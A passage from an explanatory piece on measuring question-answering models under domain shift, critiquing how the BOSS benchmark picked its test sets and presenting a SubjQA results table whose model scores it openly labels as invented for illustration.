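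Yuan and colleagues left out customer reviews for question answering because of these rules. They trained a T5 model on SQuAD and compared candidate test sets, including these four.

| Test set | Similarity of passages to SQuAD | F1 | Included in BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Yes |
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 37.5 | Yes |
| NewsQA | 52.0 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SQuADShifts | 42.8 | 89.0 | No |

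One study rejected SQuADShifts as too easy because it showed the smallest drop from the SQuAD score of 93.1, even though its passages were the least similar to SQuAD's. The study reported a single score for SQuADShifts, which could hide a larger loss on reviews. The study's count of 29,753 questions equals the combined size of the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets. For deepset's model, pooling those three sets would give an F1 of 85.7, hiding the gap between 90.8 on the New York Times and 83.3 on Amazon.

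AdversarialQA has the opposite problem as a test of domain shift. Its questions are about SQuAD's own passages, and people wrote them to fool models. The 42-point drop therefore measures the effect of harder questions on the same kind of text. BOSS is useful for finding weaknesses, but its average drop can't be used to estimate the drop when a model moves to reviews, because Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets partly for their large drops.

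### An example results table

The question counts and always-abstain scores in this table are real and use the answerable counts from Ushio and colleagues' data. All the other scores are invented for illustration.

The imaginary model is a RoBERTa-Base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, with no training or tuning on SubjQA. Its developers chose the checkpoint and threshold on held-out SQuAD training articles. The scores are averages over five training runs, and the intervals come from resampling topics (articles for SQuAD). The bottom row gives each SubjQA domain equal weight.

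Hotels have the lowest overall F1, mainly because they have the fewest unanswerable questions. Books have the lowest F1 on answerable questions, although the intervals are too wide for us to be sure.

| Test set | Answerable / all questions | EM / F1, all questions | F1 if always abstaining | F1, answerable (95% interval) | Correct abstentions, unanswerable | Human F1, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
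| SQuAD 2.0 development | 5,928 / 11,873 | 79.0 / 82.0 | 50.1 | 84 (±2) | 80% | 91 |
| Hotels | 397 / 512 | 35.7 / 52.1 | 22.5 | 47 (±7) | 70% | 71 |
| Restaurants | 136 / 266 | 48.1 / 58.3 | 48.9 | 45 (±8) | 72% | 68 |
| Movies | 154 / 291 | 49.1 / 59.7 | 47.1 | 46 (±8) | 75% | 70 |
| Books | 191 / 345 | 45.8 / 56.8 | 44.6 | 43 (±7) | 74% | 66 |
| Electronics | 238 / 358 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 33.5 | 50 (±7) | 71% | 74 |
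| Groceries | 379 / 591 | 42.0 / 55.5 | 35.9 | 48 (±7) | 69% | 72 |
| **SubjQA average** | 1,495 / 2,363 | 44.0 / 56.6 | 38.7 | 46.5 (±3) | 72% | 70 |
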